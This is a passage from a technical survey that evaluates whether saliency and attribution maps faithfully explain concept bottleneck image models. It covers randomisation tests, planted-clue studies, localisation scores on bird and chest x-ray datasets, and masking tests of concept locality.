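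$$\frac{H(\hat e) - H(e)}{H(e)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a histogram of attribution values, $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map after randomisation. A faithful method should produce a more disordered map for a random network, so a higher value is better.

No method was best on all the tasks by this measure, and guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods. But the measure uses histograms, which ignore position. If every attribution kept its value but moved from the wing to the sky, the result would be zero, the same as if nothing had moved.

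Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests by checking that small disturbances did not change the results and large ones did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of task and methods. The entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and was better in 12 of them, often by very little. The outputs of all ten attribution methods changed at least somewhat when the weights changed, so all ten pass the yes-or-no test.

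Researchers still run the parameter test in 2026, with more caution about the similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of 0.99 after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomised, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between a vision transformer's built-in maps before and after full randomisation, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Integrated Gradients changed the most of the methods compared, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

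The test takes little compute to run on the concept predictor of a CBM. If the map for "striped wing" looks the same after the user randomizes every layer, they should discard the method. The method may still be poor even if the map changes, so Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Planting a clue in bird photographs

An attribution map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. To test for this, researchers need to know which pixels the network uses. An early attempt, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes.

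However, a network may not use a planted clue if another works equally well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Its creators had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images could be highly accurate using the background alone, the animal alone or both.

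They collected 1,200 new photographs of each species in pairs that a network trained on CUB often confused. For each pair they assigned the two labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. Then they altered every image that had one of the two labels, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would average only 50% accuracy, so one that reaches 95% on the test images must be using it.

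They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% passed 95% accuracy. For these they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the altered region $R$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The region counts even in images without the alteration, because a network can use the alteration's absence as a clue. Zhou and colleagues expected values close to 100%, but none of the five methods, which included Gradients and SmoothGrad, reached that consistently. SHAP scored highest, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map spread evenly over the image would have scored 40%.

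A target of 100% is perhaps too strict. High accuracy proves that a network uses the clue, but its score may still respond a little to other pixels, and these small attributions add up when a formula sums absolute values over a whole image. Even so, 69% is a poor result for the best method on such a simple task. Zhou and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, which give the researcher more control but make the images and networks less realistic.

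### Clues that nobody suspects

Someone who inspects a model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation on hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They trained networks on images in which one class carried an artificial signal: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. On the hand x-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty.

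To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the marked class, they called the network spurious. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared maps from Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, using SSIM:

| Maps compared | Meaning of high similarity | Finding |
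|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a marked image, and an ideal map of the signal alone | The method can confirm a suspicion | Works for tags and stripes, less well for blur |
| Spurious and normal networks on unmarked images | The user gets no warning | No method reliably revealed the problem |
| Spurious and normal networks on marked images | The method can raise a false alarm | Attribution methods were prone to false alarms |

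The result for unmarked images is not entirely due to flaws in the methods, because an image without a hospital tag has no tag pixels for a faithful map to highlight. The false alarms are more worrying, because the normal network hardly responds to the signal. For Integrated Gradients, one possible cause is that a bright tag on a dark x-ray is far from the black baseline, so even a small gradient can produce a large attribution. The weaknesses of SSIM also affect these comparisons.

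Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, scores from TCAV (a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output), or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped participants detect the problem if they hadn't been told about possible spurious signals. Among those who had been told, SmoothGrad and the training images still didn't help, and TCAV helped only when the signals were visible.

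*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output that the signal should affect. For a CBM, someone who suspects that a hospital tag raises the "bone spur" score should therefore make the map for that concept on tagged x-rays.

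### Maps that change when the prediction does not

Randomisation tests check whether maps change when they should, but maps can also change when they shouldn't. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that Kindermans et al. and Ghorbani et al. have both shown that people can manipulate maps in unintended ways.

Kindermans and colleagues add the same constant to every input and adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same. For example, the model $S = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 for the input (1, 3), and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 2 to the first pixel and 3 to the second. If we add 4 to both pixels, a second model that subtracts 4 before doing the same calculation still outputs 5. But with the same zero baseline, the attributions for the new input (5, 7) are 10 and 7, so the first pixel now ranks above the second.

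The shift doesn't affect Gradients or SmoothGrad, because the derivatives are 2 and 1 in both models. Integrated Gradients also gives its original answer if the user adds 4 to the baseline. The example shows the problem with a fixed baseline of zero, which represents a different image after the shift.

Ghorbani and colleagues instead make small changes to the image that rearrange the attribution map but leave the prediction the same, as Chen and colleagues did with the windflower.

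A map can be unstable in this way and still be faithful, because each derivative is correct even when tiny fluctuations in the output make it change sharply. But someone who wants to know why a model predicted "striped wing" expects almost the same answer for two photographs that look identical, and SmoothGrad's averaging helps to provide it.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

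Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They consider a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. For example, the user may want to know whether raising a pixel's value slightly would raise the score or lower it. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

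$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee to beat guessing. "Linear" here requires only that, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends on that feature's function alone.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black leg with a black baseline fails this condition, but its attribution is zero whatever the model. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with a wide range of piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

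A single pixel is enough to show the idea. Let its value be 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a baseline of 0. By completeness its attribution is $S(1) - S(0)$, which four different models can produce as follows:

| Model | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with slope 1 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at 0.8, then falls with slope 1 | 1 | −1 | Score falls |
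| Rises from 0 to 1 at 0.8, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Falls from 0 to −0.2 at 0.8, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 | Score rises |

All four attributions correctly describe the change from the baseline. They mislead only a user who takes them as predictions about small changes to the photograph. The proof generalises this example by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

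A worst-case theorem does not show that trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases, both at predicting the direction of the effect and at finding the features that mattered. On tabular data, Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. This is weak evidence about how the methods perform on a region as large as a wing, however, because a small change to one pixel hardly affects most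 image classifiers.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair of features). The proof requires only that equally good models exist that rank the features differently. For example, if one CBM predicts "striped wing" from the wing and an equally accurate one predicts it from the beak, a faithful ranking must differ between the two models.

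Some questions remain answerable. In a linear model, complete and linear methods correctly show the effect of each feature. In any differentiable model, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that $n$ random trials of one feature can detect an effect with no false alarms and a sensitivity of

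$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. Varying ten features independently takes roughly 20,000 trials for a similar guarantee, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A user who wants to know whether "striped wing" depends on the wing can avoid most of this cost by changing all the wing's pixels together, though the answer then covers only the kinds of change that the user tries.

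## Measuring whether a map falls on the right part of the image

Localisation tests compare a map with a region that a person has marked, such as the outline of a wing. They don't require altering photographs or retraining the model, but they measure agreement with that person's marking, so a map that is faithful to the model can get a low score.

### Four ways to score a map

The *pointing game* uses only a map's brightest pixel. A map scores a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked region, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit. The test is simple, but a single stray bright pixel can turn a hit into a miss.

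CUB gives a point for each body part and no outline, so there is no region to hit. Furby and colleagues therefore devised the *distance pointing game* for their 2023 study of bird models. It averages the distance between the brightest pixel $p_n$ and the marked point $q_n$ over $N$ images:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert p_n - q_n \rVert.$$

This measure ignores the size of the part. A peak 30 pixels from the centre of a large wing may still be on the wing, but one 30 pixels from the centre of an eye is almost certainly outside the eye.

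The *Energy Pointing Game* (EPG) uses the whole map. If $A^+$ is the map with its negative values set to zero, and $M$ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, then

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{i} M_i A^+_i}{\sum_{i} A^+_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the region.

The fourth measure, *intersection over union* (IoU), compares shapes. The researcher keeps only the pixels whose attribution is above a chosen threshold. The IoU is the area these pixels share with the marked region, divided by the total area the two cover together.

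To see how the measures differ, imagine a picture of 100 squares in which the bird covers 12 squares and its wing covers 5 of those. Four maps for "striped wing" would score as follows, with an IoU threshold of half the maximum:

| Map | Pointing game | EPG | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the whole picture | 5% chance of a hit | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Even over the bird | 42% chance of a hit | 0.42 | 0.42 |
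| 10 on one wing square, 1 everywhere else | Hit | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Even over the wing | Hit | 1 | 1 |

The third map wins the pointing game although 87% of its attribution lies off the wing.

### What a useless map would score

A completely even map contains no information, and its EPG equals the region's share of the image, so that share is the chance level. A score of 0.06 is only slightly above chance for a part that covers 5% of the image, but it is twelve times the chance level for a part that covers 0.5%. EPG scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the size of the regions.

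For concepts, beating this chance level is a weak result. The map that covers the bird evenly has an EPG of 0.42, more than eight times chance, but doesn't separate the wing from the rest of the bird. The score of this even map is a better baseline for checking whether the model distinguishes "striped wing" from "striped breast".

Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient can also beat chance without help from the model, because both multiply by a pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose a wing covers 5% of a photograph, and its pixels are four times as far from the black baseline as the other pixels. Random gradients would then give an EPG of about

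$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.17.$$

A researcher can check for this by scoring the maps that a network with random weights produces for the same photographs. Scoring a map that always peaks at the centre of the picture also helps, since photographers tend to put the bird there.

### Chest x-rays and the human benchmark

The most detailed evidence about targets comes from medicine. CheXlocalize, published in 2022, is a collection of chest x-rays from Stanford Hospital with outlines of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others also outlined each finding and marked its most representative point, which provides a human benchmark for IoU and hit rate. These three knew which findings each x-ray contained and only had to locate them.

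The team that built the collection tested seven attribution methods on convolutional networks that predicted the findings directly from the x-ray. They tested Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and a Grad-CAM variant on three network designs, and the other four methods on only one of these, DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally located findings best. All seven methods, including Integrated Gradients, did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower.

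The IoU comparison may be somewhat unfair to Integrated Gradients because its maps consist of specks, while Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs that fill an outline more easily. A map that highlights every third pixel of a lesion and nothing else has a perfect EPG of 1 but an IoU of only 0.33. The hit rate avoids this problem but depends on a single pixel, which is a weakness for a speckled map.

Small, elongated and irregular findings were the hardest to locate. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% below the radiologists'. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's classification score was 0.969 out of 1, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Bone spurs are also small and irregular, so maps for that concept could well miss them too.

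Radiologists are not a perfect standard either. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. The edges of these areas are often hazy, and experts probably draw them differently. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

These results came from ensembles of 30 networks. Using the best single network for each finding lowered the IoU for all ten, so a hospital with one model should expect less accurate maps. Confident predictions tended to have better maps, but the rank correlation between confidence and IoU was only 0.285 over all findings. The team could not tell whether the poor localisation came from the networks or from the attribution methods.

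CheXlocalize is still in use. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on nine of its ten findings and compares their hit rates with those of the radiologists and the Grad-CAM maps. In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported Grad-CAM results for newly tested classifiers on 520 findings with a radiologist benchmark:

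| Source of the point | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 | 57.5% |
| Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 38.1% |

The hit rates also varied between collections. Across all annotated findings, DenseNet-121 scored 48.7% on x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 54.1% on those from Stanford and 32.7% on a Vietnamese collection. The transformer scored 18.8%, 36.8% and 22.4% on the same three collections. On the NIH x-rays, Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a fixed point near the middle of the chest would also hit it often.

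Findings that are targets for these networks can be concepts for others. In a later study, Furby and colleagues trained a CBM on the larger collection that the Stanford x-rays come from, with 13 observations such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts and "no findings" as the target. A map for "edema" is calculated the same way whether edema is a target or a concept, but a bird model's concept labels differ from radiologists' labels in ways that could affect where the maps fall.

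### The bird maps of 2021

The best-known evidence about concept maps is a set of pictures. Margeloiu and colleagues used Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to make maps for each of three bird concepts ("wing pattern", "leg color" and "bill shape") in a jointly trained CBM and an independently trained one.

For "wing pattern", the Integrated Gradients maps of both models covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model. The paper describes the maps in general, including those for "bill shape", as consistently highlighting areas outside the concept.

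The wing and leg maps fail in different ways. A map that covers the whole bird includes the wing, so its EPG would be above chance. A leg map that leaves out the leg would have an EPG close to zero, which is below chance. Showing that a wing map is too broad also requires judging how much attribution may fall outside the wing. Looking at a heatmap does not settle this, because choices about colours and capping affect how broad the map appears.

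Margeloiu and colleagues relied on visual inspection and reported no localisation score, so their pictures don't show how often the maps fall on the wrong part of the image. The pictures also cover only three of the model's 112 concepts.

Comparing methods and models rules out some explanations for why the maps missed the leg. The baseline can make dark legs disappear from an Integrated Gradients map, but Gradients and SmoothGrad have no baseline, and their maps missed the leg too. The species loss cannot be the whole cause, since an independent model's concept predictor is trained without it. However, all three methods use the same network's gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated tests.

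In the abstract, Margeloiu and colleagues write that the concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". They are more cautious in the body, where they suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks and call for better ones. If the methods are unsuitable, the maps cannot support the abstract's conclusion about the models.

### How far the peak lies from the part

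Furby and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a measurement called the distance pointing game. They applied it to their independent model, which had the highest concept accuracy, using the CUB validation photographs. They compared plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad noise.

The average distance from the map's peak to the body part was similar for LRP and plain gradients. For most parts, it was about a third longer for smoothed Integrated Gradients. The pattern was the same when Furby and colleagues kept only the shortest 10% of distances to exclude noisy maps.

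Even LRP's average distance was around 100 pixels, on images of 299 by 299 pixels. A circle with that radius has 35% of the area of the image. If bird parts were scattered evenly over the photographs, always choosing the centre would give an average error of 114 pixels, and choosing a pixel at random would give 156. The error from choosing the centre would be smaller if the parts cluster near the middle, so LRP may have done no better than a rule that ignores the photograph. For Integrated Gradients, an error a third larger would be about 133 pixels, which is within the range expected from random points.

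The average error can also be compared with the size of a bird. In the CUB training set, the bird covers about 12% of the photograph on average, according to the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list. If a bird of this size were round, two random points on it would be about 53 pixels apart on average in a 299-pixel image. An average error of 100 pixels therefore suggests that many peaks were not on the bird. This estimate is rough, because real birds are longer than they are wide, and cropping a photograph enlarges the bird relative to the frame. A few peaks in distant corners can also raise an average considerably, and they would have affected a median less.

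Furby and colleagues attribute LRP's advantage to the way it groups relevance into regions, which filters out noise, whereas Integrated Gradients scores each pixel separately. This doesn't explain why plain gradients did as well as LRP, since gradient maps are speckled too. Integrated Gradients may have done worse partly because it multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which can move the map's peak to a very bright or very dark pixel even if the gradient there is modest.

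The noise setting could also matter, because they used a standard deviation of 0.2 and the strength of that noise depends on how the images are scaled. They tested Integrated Gradients only with added noise, so their results don't show how much of the extra distance came from the smoothing.

### Energy scores for six CBMs in 2026

CBM-Bench is the broadest test of concept localisation so far. Alshami and colleagues calculated EPG for six supervised CBMs on three datasets. One was the standard CBM, and the others change how the bottleneck represents concepts, for example by giving each concept a vector instead of a single score (CEM) or by predicting the concepts one after another (AR-CBM). All six used ResNet-50, and the results are averages over three training runs.

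Besides CUB, they used PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, whose concepts are object parts such as "snake head" or "left wing". People have outlined these parts in the images. Concept accuracy was at least 95% in most cases, but the EPG scores were low:

| Dataset | Average size of the marked region | Input×Gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12% (whole bird) | 0.22–0.29 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 |
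| PartImageNet | 7% | 0.11–0.12 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 0.05–0.06 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 |

Each range runs from the lowest-scoring CBM to the highest. The sizes are averages over the training images, and they affect how to interpret the scores. On Pascal-Part, Input×Gradient maps were on average no better than chance at locating a part, and Grad-CAM maps were barely better.

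Some example maps for the standard CBM on PartImageNet show the same pattern. With Input×Gradient, the EPG was close to the part's average share of an image for four of the five parts:

| Part | Average share of the image | EPG of the example map |
|---|---|---|
| Car side mirror | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Quadruped tail | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Snake head | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Reptile head | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Quadruped body | 12.6% | 17.2% |

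Across PartImageNet, every method did better than chance, but none did as well as a map spread evenly over the object would. The dataset divides 11 kinds of object into 40 parts. If the parts make up the whole object, the even map's EPG scores add up to 1 across them, so its average over all 40 concepts would be at least 11/40, or about 0.28. The best result in the benchmark was 0.23. The CBMs' maps must have put a good deal of attribution on the background or on the wrong part of the object.

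For Grad-CAM, low resolution accounts for some of this. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. A car's side mirror covers 0.47% on average. Even if Grad-CAM highlighted only the cell that contains the mirror, its EPG could not exceed about 0.23, and smoothing the map to full size would lower the score further. Input×Gradient assigns a value to each pixel, so it has no such limit.

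The CUB scores are much better, but the test was probably easier. Among the CUB masks, Alshami and colleagues list sizes only for those that outline the whole bird. If the scores were computed with these masks, a Guided Grad-CAM score of 0.68 means that 68% of the positive attribution fell on the bird. It would not show whether the map for "striped wing" highlighted the wing.

Guided Grad-CAM's lead over the other methods may also overstate how well it explains the CBM. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation, which tends to draw the outlines in a photograph even when the network's weights are random. A sharp bird has more outlines than a blurred background, so part of the high score may come from the photograph rather than from what the CBM learned.

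### Rankings that depend on the method

A user might accept that the absolute scores are uncertain and still hope to find out which CBM localises its concepts best. The three attribution methods give different answers. On CUB, MCBM, a model that limits the extra information in each concept's representation, came last with both Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but shared first place with Input×Gradient. Alshami and colleagues calculated the rank correlations between the orders in which each pair of methods placed the six CBMs:

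| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the nine correlations does, and it compares two methods that share a component. The models' scores are also often close, so small differences between training runs could change their order.

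This uncertainty carries over into other numbers. Alshami and colleagues combine EPG with measures of leakage and concept purity into a score for the risk of correcting a CBM's concepts by hand:

$$\text{risk} = \text{leakage} + (1 - \mathrm{EPG}) + (1 - \text{purity}).$$

For the standard CBM on CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM raises the EPG from 0.280 to 0.652. The risk score falls by 0.37, although the model and its response to corrections do not change. The paper describes the score as a heuristic that does not replace its separate parts.

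They conclude that weak localisation is not an artefact of a single attribution method, because all three methods gave modest EPG scores even where concept accuracy was high. But a small marked region can also produce a modest score, so the comparison with a map spread evenly over the object supports their conclusion better. That comparison still doesn't show whether the weak localisation comes from the CBMs or the maps.

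The EPG results do not include Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. Input×Gradient is the nearest substitute, but Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, which can change a map a great deal. The location test by Nishankar and colleagues included all three standard methods, but only for target predictions. Since its rankings carried over poorly between networks, a result for ResNet-50 may not apply to a CBM with a vision transformer.

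### Maps that are consistent, and maps that hit

When no one has outlined the parts, a researcher can still test whether a concept's maps highlight similar things in different photographs, a property Alshami and colleagues call semantic coherence. They use DINOv2, a separate pretrained vision network, to compute a list of features for each location in an image. For each photograph, they average these features, giving more weight to locations with more positive attribution. They then compute the cosine similarity of the averages for every pair of photographs that show the concept.

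The six CBMs scored between 46% and 52% on CUB, 42% and 45% on PartImageNet, and 34% and 40% on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps are fairly consistent but too broad, often covering the whole object or its surroundings. The measure cannot distinguish a map that always highlights the wing from one that always highlights the breast. Two maps that cover entire birds may also score quite high because birds resemble one another.

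Concept maps can score well. In the later study, Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, with concepts such as "four of clubs" and accurate labels for each image. They measured how much of the positive LRP relevance on the three cards fell on the card matching the concept. A map that spread relevance evenly across the cards would score 33%. When the combinations of cards varied enough, most concepts scored between 70% and 80%, while an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored far lower.

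## Telling a misleading map from a model that looks elsewhere

When Margeloiu and colleagues made maps for "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Perhaps the concept predictor uses the leg and the maps fail to show it. Or perhaps it uses other parts of the photograph, and the maps are right to leave the leg dark. Looking harder at the maps cannot settle this, because both explanations predict the same picture. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes the photograph or the training labels:

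| Change | If the map is misleading | If the model looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the leg | The concept score falls | The score hardly changes |
| Hide the pixels that the map marks | The score hardly changes | The score falls |
| Train again with labels that force the model to use the leg | New maps still miss the leg | New maps move to the leg |

The two explanations can also both be true. A model might predict leg colour from the head while its map highlights the breast. Or it might use the leg and the head as substitutes, so that either one is enough for a high score. Hiding the leg then doesn't change the score, even though the model uses the leg.

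### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a concept predictor respects locality. Each test changes something outside the concept's region and measures how much the concept score moves.

*Locality leakage* looks for the worst case. For an image $x$ with $k$ concepts, it is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'}\;\big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|,$$

where $x'$ may differ from $x$ in any way outside the region of concept $j$. An optimiser searches for the most damaging change. A leakage of 1 means that it can push every concept score from one extreme to the other without touching the pixels that show the concept.

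*Locality intervention* uses only real images, which avoids unnatural inputs. It finds the two images that have the same true value for a concept but the most different predicted scores. However, the measure also counts ordinary prediction errors. A predictor that used only wing pixels would still get a bad result if it gave a wrong score for one blurred wing.

*Locality masking*, the measure most relevant to the missing leg, covers part of the image with a fixed colour. It measures the average absolute change in a concept's score when the mask covers that concept's own region (relevant masking) and when it covers the region of an unrelated concept (irrelevant masking). A predictor that respects locality should have a high value for relevant masking and a low value for irrelevant masking.

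Raman and colleagues first measured leakage on simple pictures with one to eight positions, each showing a triangle or a square. The shapes varied independently, so the shape in one position did not help predict the shape in another. Every network reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0 when the number of parameters, or the size of the input area that affects each unit, was held constant.

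However, depth is not a general cause of leakage. In fully connected networks with 15 units per layer, leakage averaged 0.97 with one layer, 0.57 with two and 0.74 with three, and it varied a lot between runs. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training brought leakage below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

High leakage does not show that a network looks elsewhere on ordinary images. An optimiser can fool most networks with changes that never occur in practice, so a network that relies on the leg in every real photograph could still have a leakage of 1. For example, the table in the same paper lists a leakage of 1.000 for the seven-layer network on the shape pictures, but a relevant masking value of 0.500 and an irrelevant one of only 0.052. (The caption describes masking as redundant on these pictures, so it is not entirely clear how these values were obtained.) If triangles and squares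 are equally common, a predictor that depends entirely on its object should score 0.5 when that object is covered, because it must output the same value $p$ every time, and the average of $|1-p|$ and $|0-p|$ is 0.5 for any $p$.

### Hiding the part

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example in which the map and the removal test agree. A standard CBM predicted "gray forehead" for a bird with a probability of 86.4%, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the underparts. After they removed the bird's whole head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%. The model evidently did not need the forehead. Showing that it used the underparts would require removing those as well.

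Raman and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale. On CUB, they covered each body part with a black circle whose radius was 30% of the image's width, leaving out any pixels that were closer to another part. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the concepts were ten kinds of object, and the mask was the box around the object. The average changes in concept score were:

| Model | Dataset | Relevant part hidden | Irrelevant part hidden |
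|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Standard CBM | COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM | COCO | 0.024 | 0.020 |

For the standard CBM on CUB, hiding the tail affected the score for tail colour about as much as hiding another part did. On COCO, hiding the relevant object had about one and a half times the effect of hiding an irrelevant one. COCO labels record which objects are in each picture, but objects such as bowls and spoons tend to appear together, which may be why the gap is not larger.

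The absolute values are hard to interpret because they average over all concepts, including those the bird does not have, and a score already near zero cannot fall when the part is hidden. If a fifth of the concepts were present and hiding a part always sent its scores to zero, the average change would be only 0.2. Comparing the two columns is more informative, and by that measure CEM is no more local than the standard CBM on CUB, because its scores respond weakly to both masks. Raman and colleagues still recommend models of this kind, mainly because they had lower leakage on the shape pictures.

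One objection is that the mask itself disturbs the network. A black disc is an odd thing to find on a bird, and for a concept such as "black tail" it even supplies the right colour. The irrelevant mask is a control for this disturbance, but an imperfect one. If the disturbance and the true effect of losing the part were independent and roughly normal, they would combine like random errors, and the true effect on CUB would be about

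$$\sqrt{0.113^2 - 0.107^2} \approx 0.036,$$

which is six times the simple difference of 0.006, though still small. The masks also differ in size. An eye that sits close to the beak and crown gets a small mask, while the masks on unrelated parts may be much larger, which works against finding any effect for small parts.

Raman and colleagues checked two of these choices. When they filled the masked area with the average training colour instead of black, hiding the belly still changed the scores for the back and forehead about as much as those for the belly. For tail concepts, they also gradually enlarged the mask, looking only at predictions with at least 75% confidence. Even a radius of 30% of the image's width, which can cover more than a quarter of the picture, did not change these predictions much. It is more plausible that the model infers the tail's colour from the rest of the bird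 than that a mask artefact keeps the score high once the tail is hidden.

Models that take their concepts from a language model behave similarly. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) set every pixel in the box around a concept's part to zero. On CUB, the concept scores of two earlier label-free models fell to 87% and 90% of their original values. The test had no control mask, so some of this small drop may have come from the black rectangle rather than the loss of the part.

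### Why correlated concepts let a model look elsewhere

If a model can predict the tail's colour without the tail, the training data must contain other clues to it. Raman and colleagues state a theorem about how good such clues can be. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to another concept. Whenever a clue is present, it gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

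$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The first term covers wrong clues, and the second covers images with no clue. With ten clues that are each present in 30% of images and wrong 2% of the time, the bound is $0.02 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.048$. A model could then get "black tail" right in more than 95% of images without using any tail pixels.

The second term is correct only if the clues are independent, a condition missing from the theorem. If all ten clues always appear together, the chance that none is present is 0.7 rather than $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. Colours on a bird often go together, so the bound can be far too optimistic. But class-level labels make the argument stronger than the theorem does, because the species alone determines every concept. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might still find one that uses the tail.

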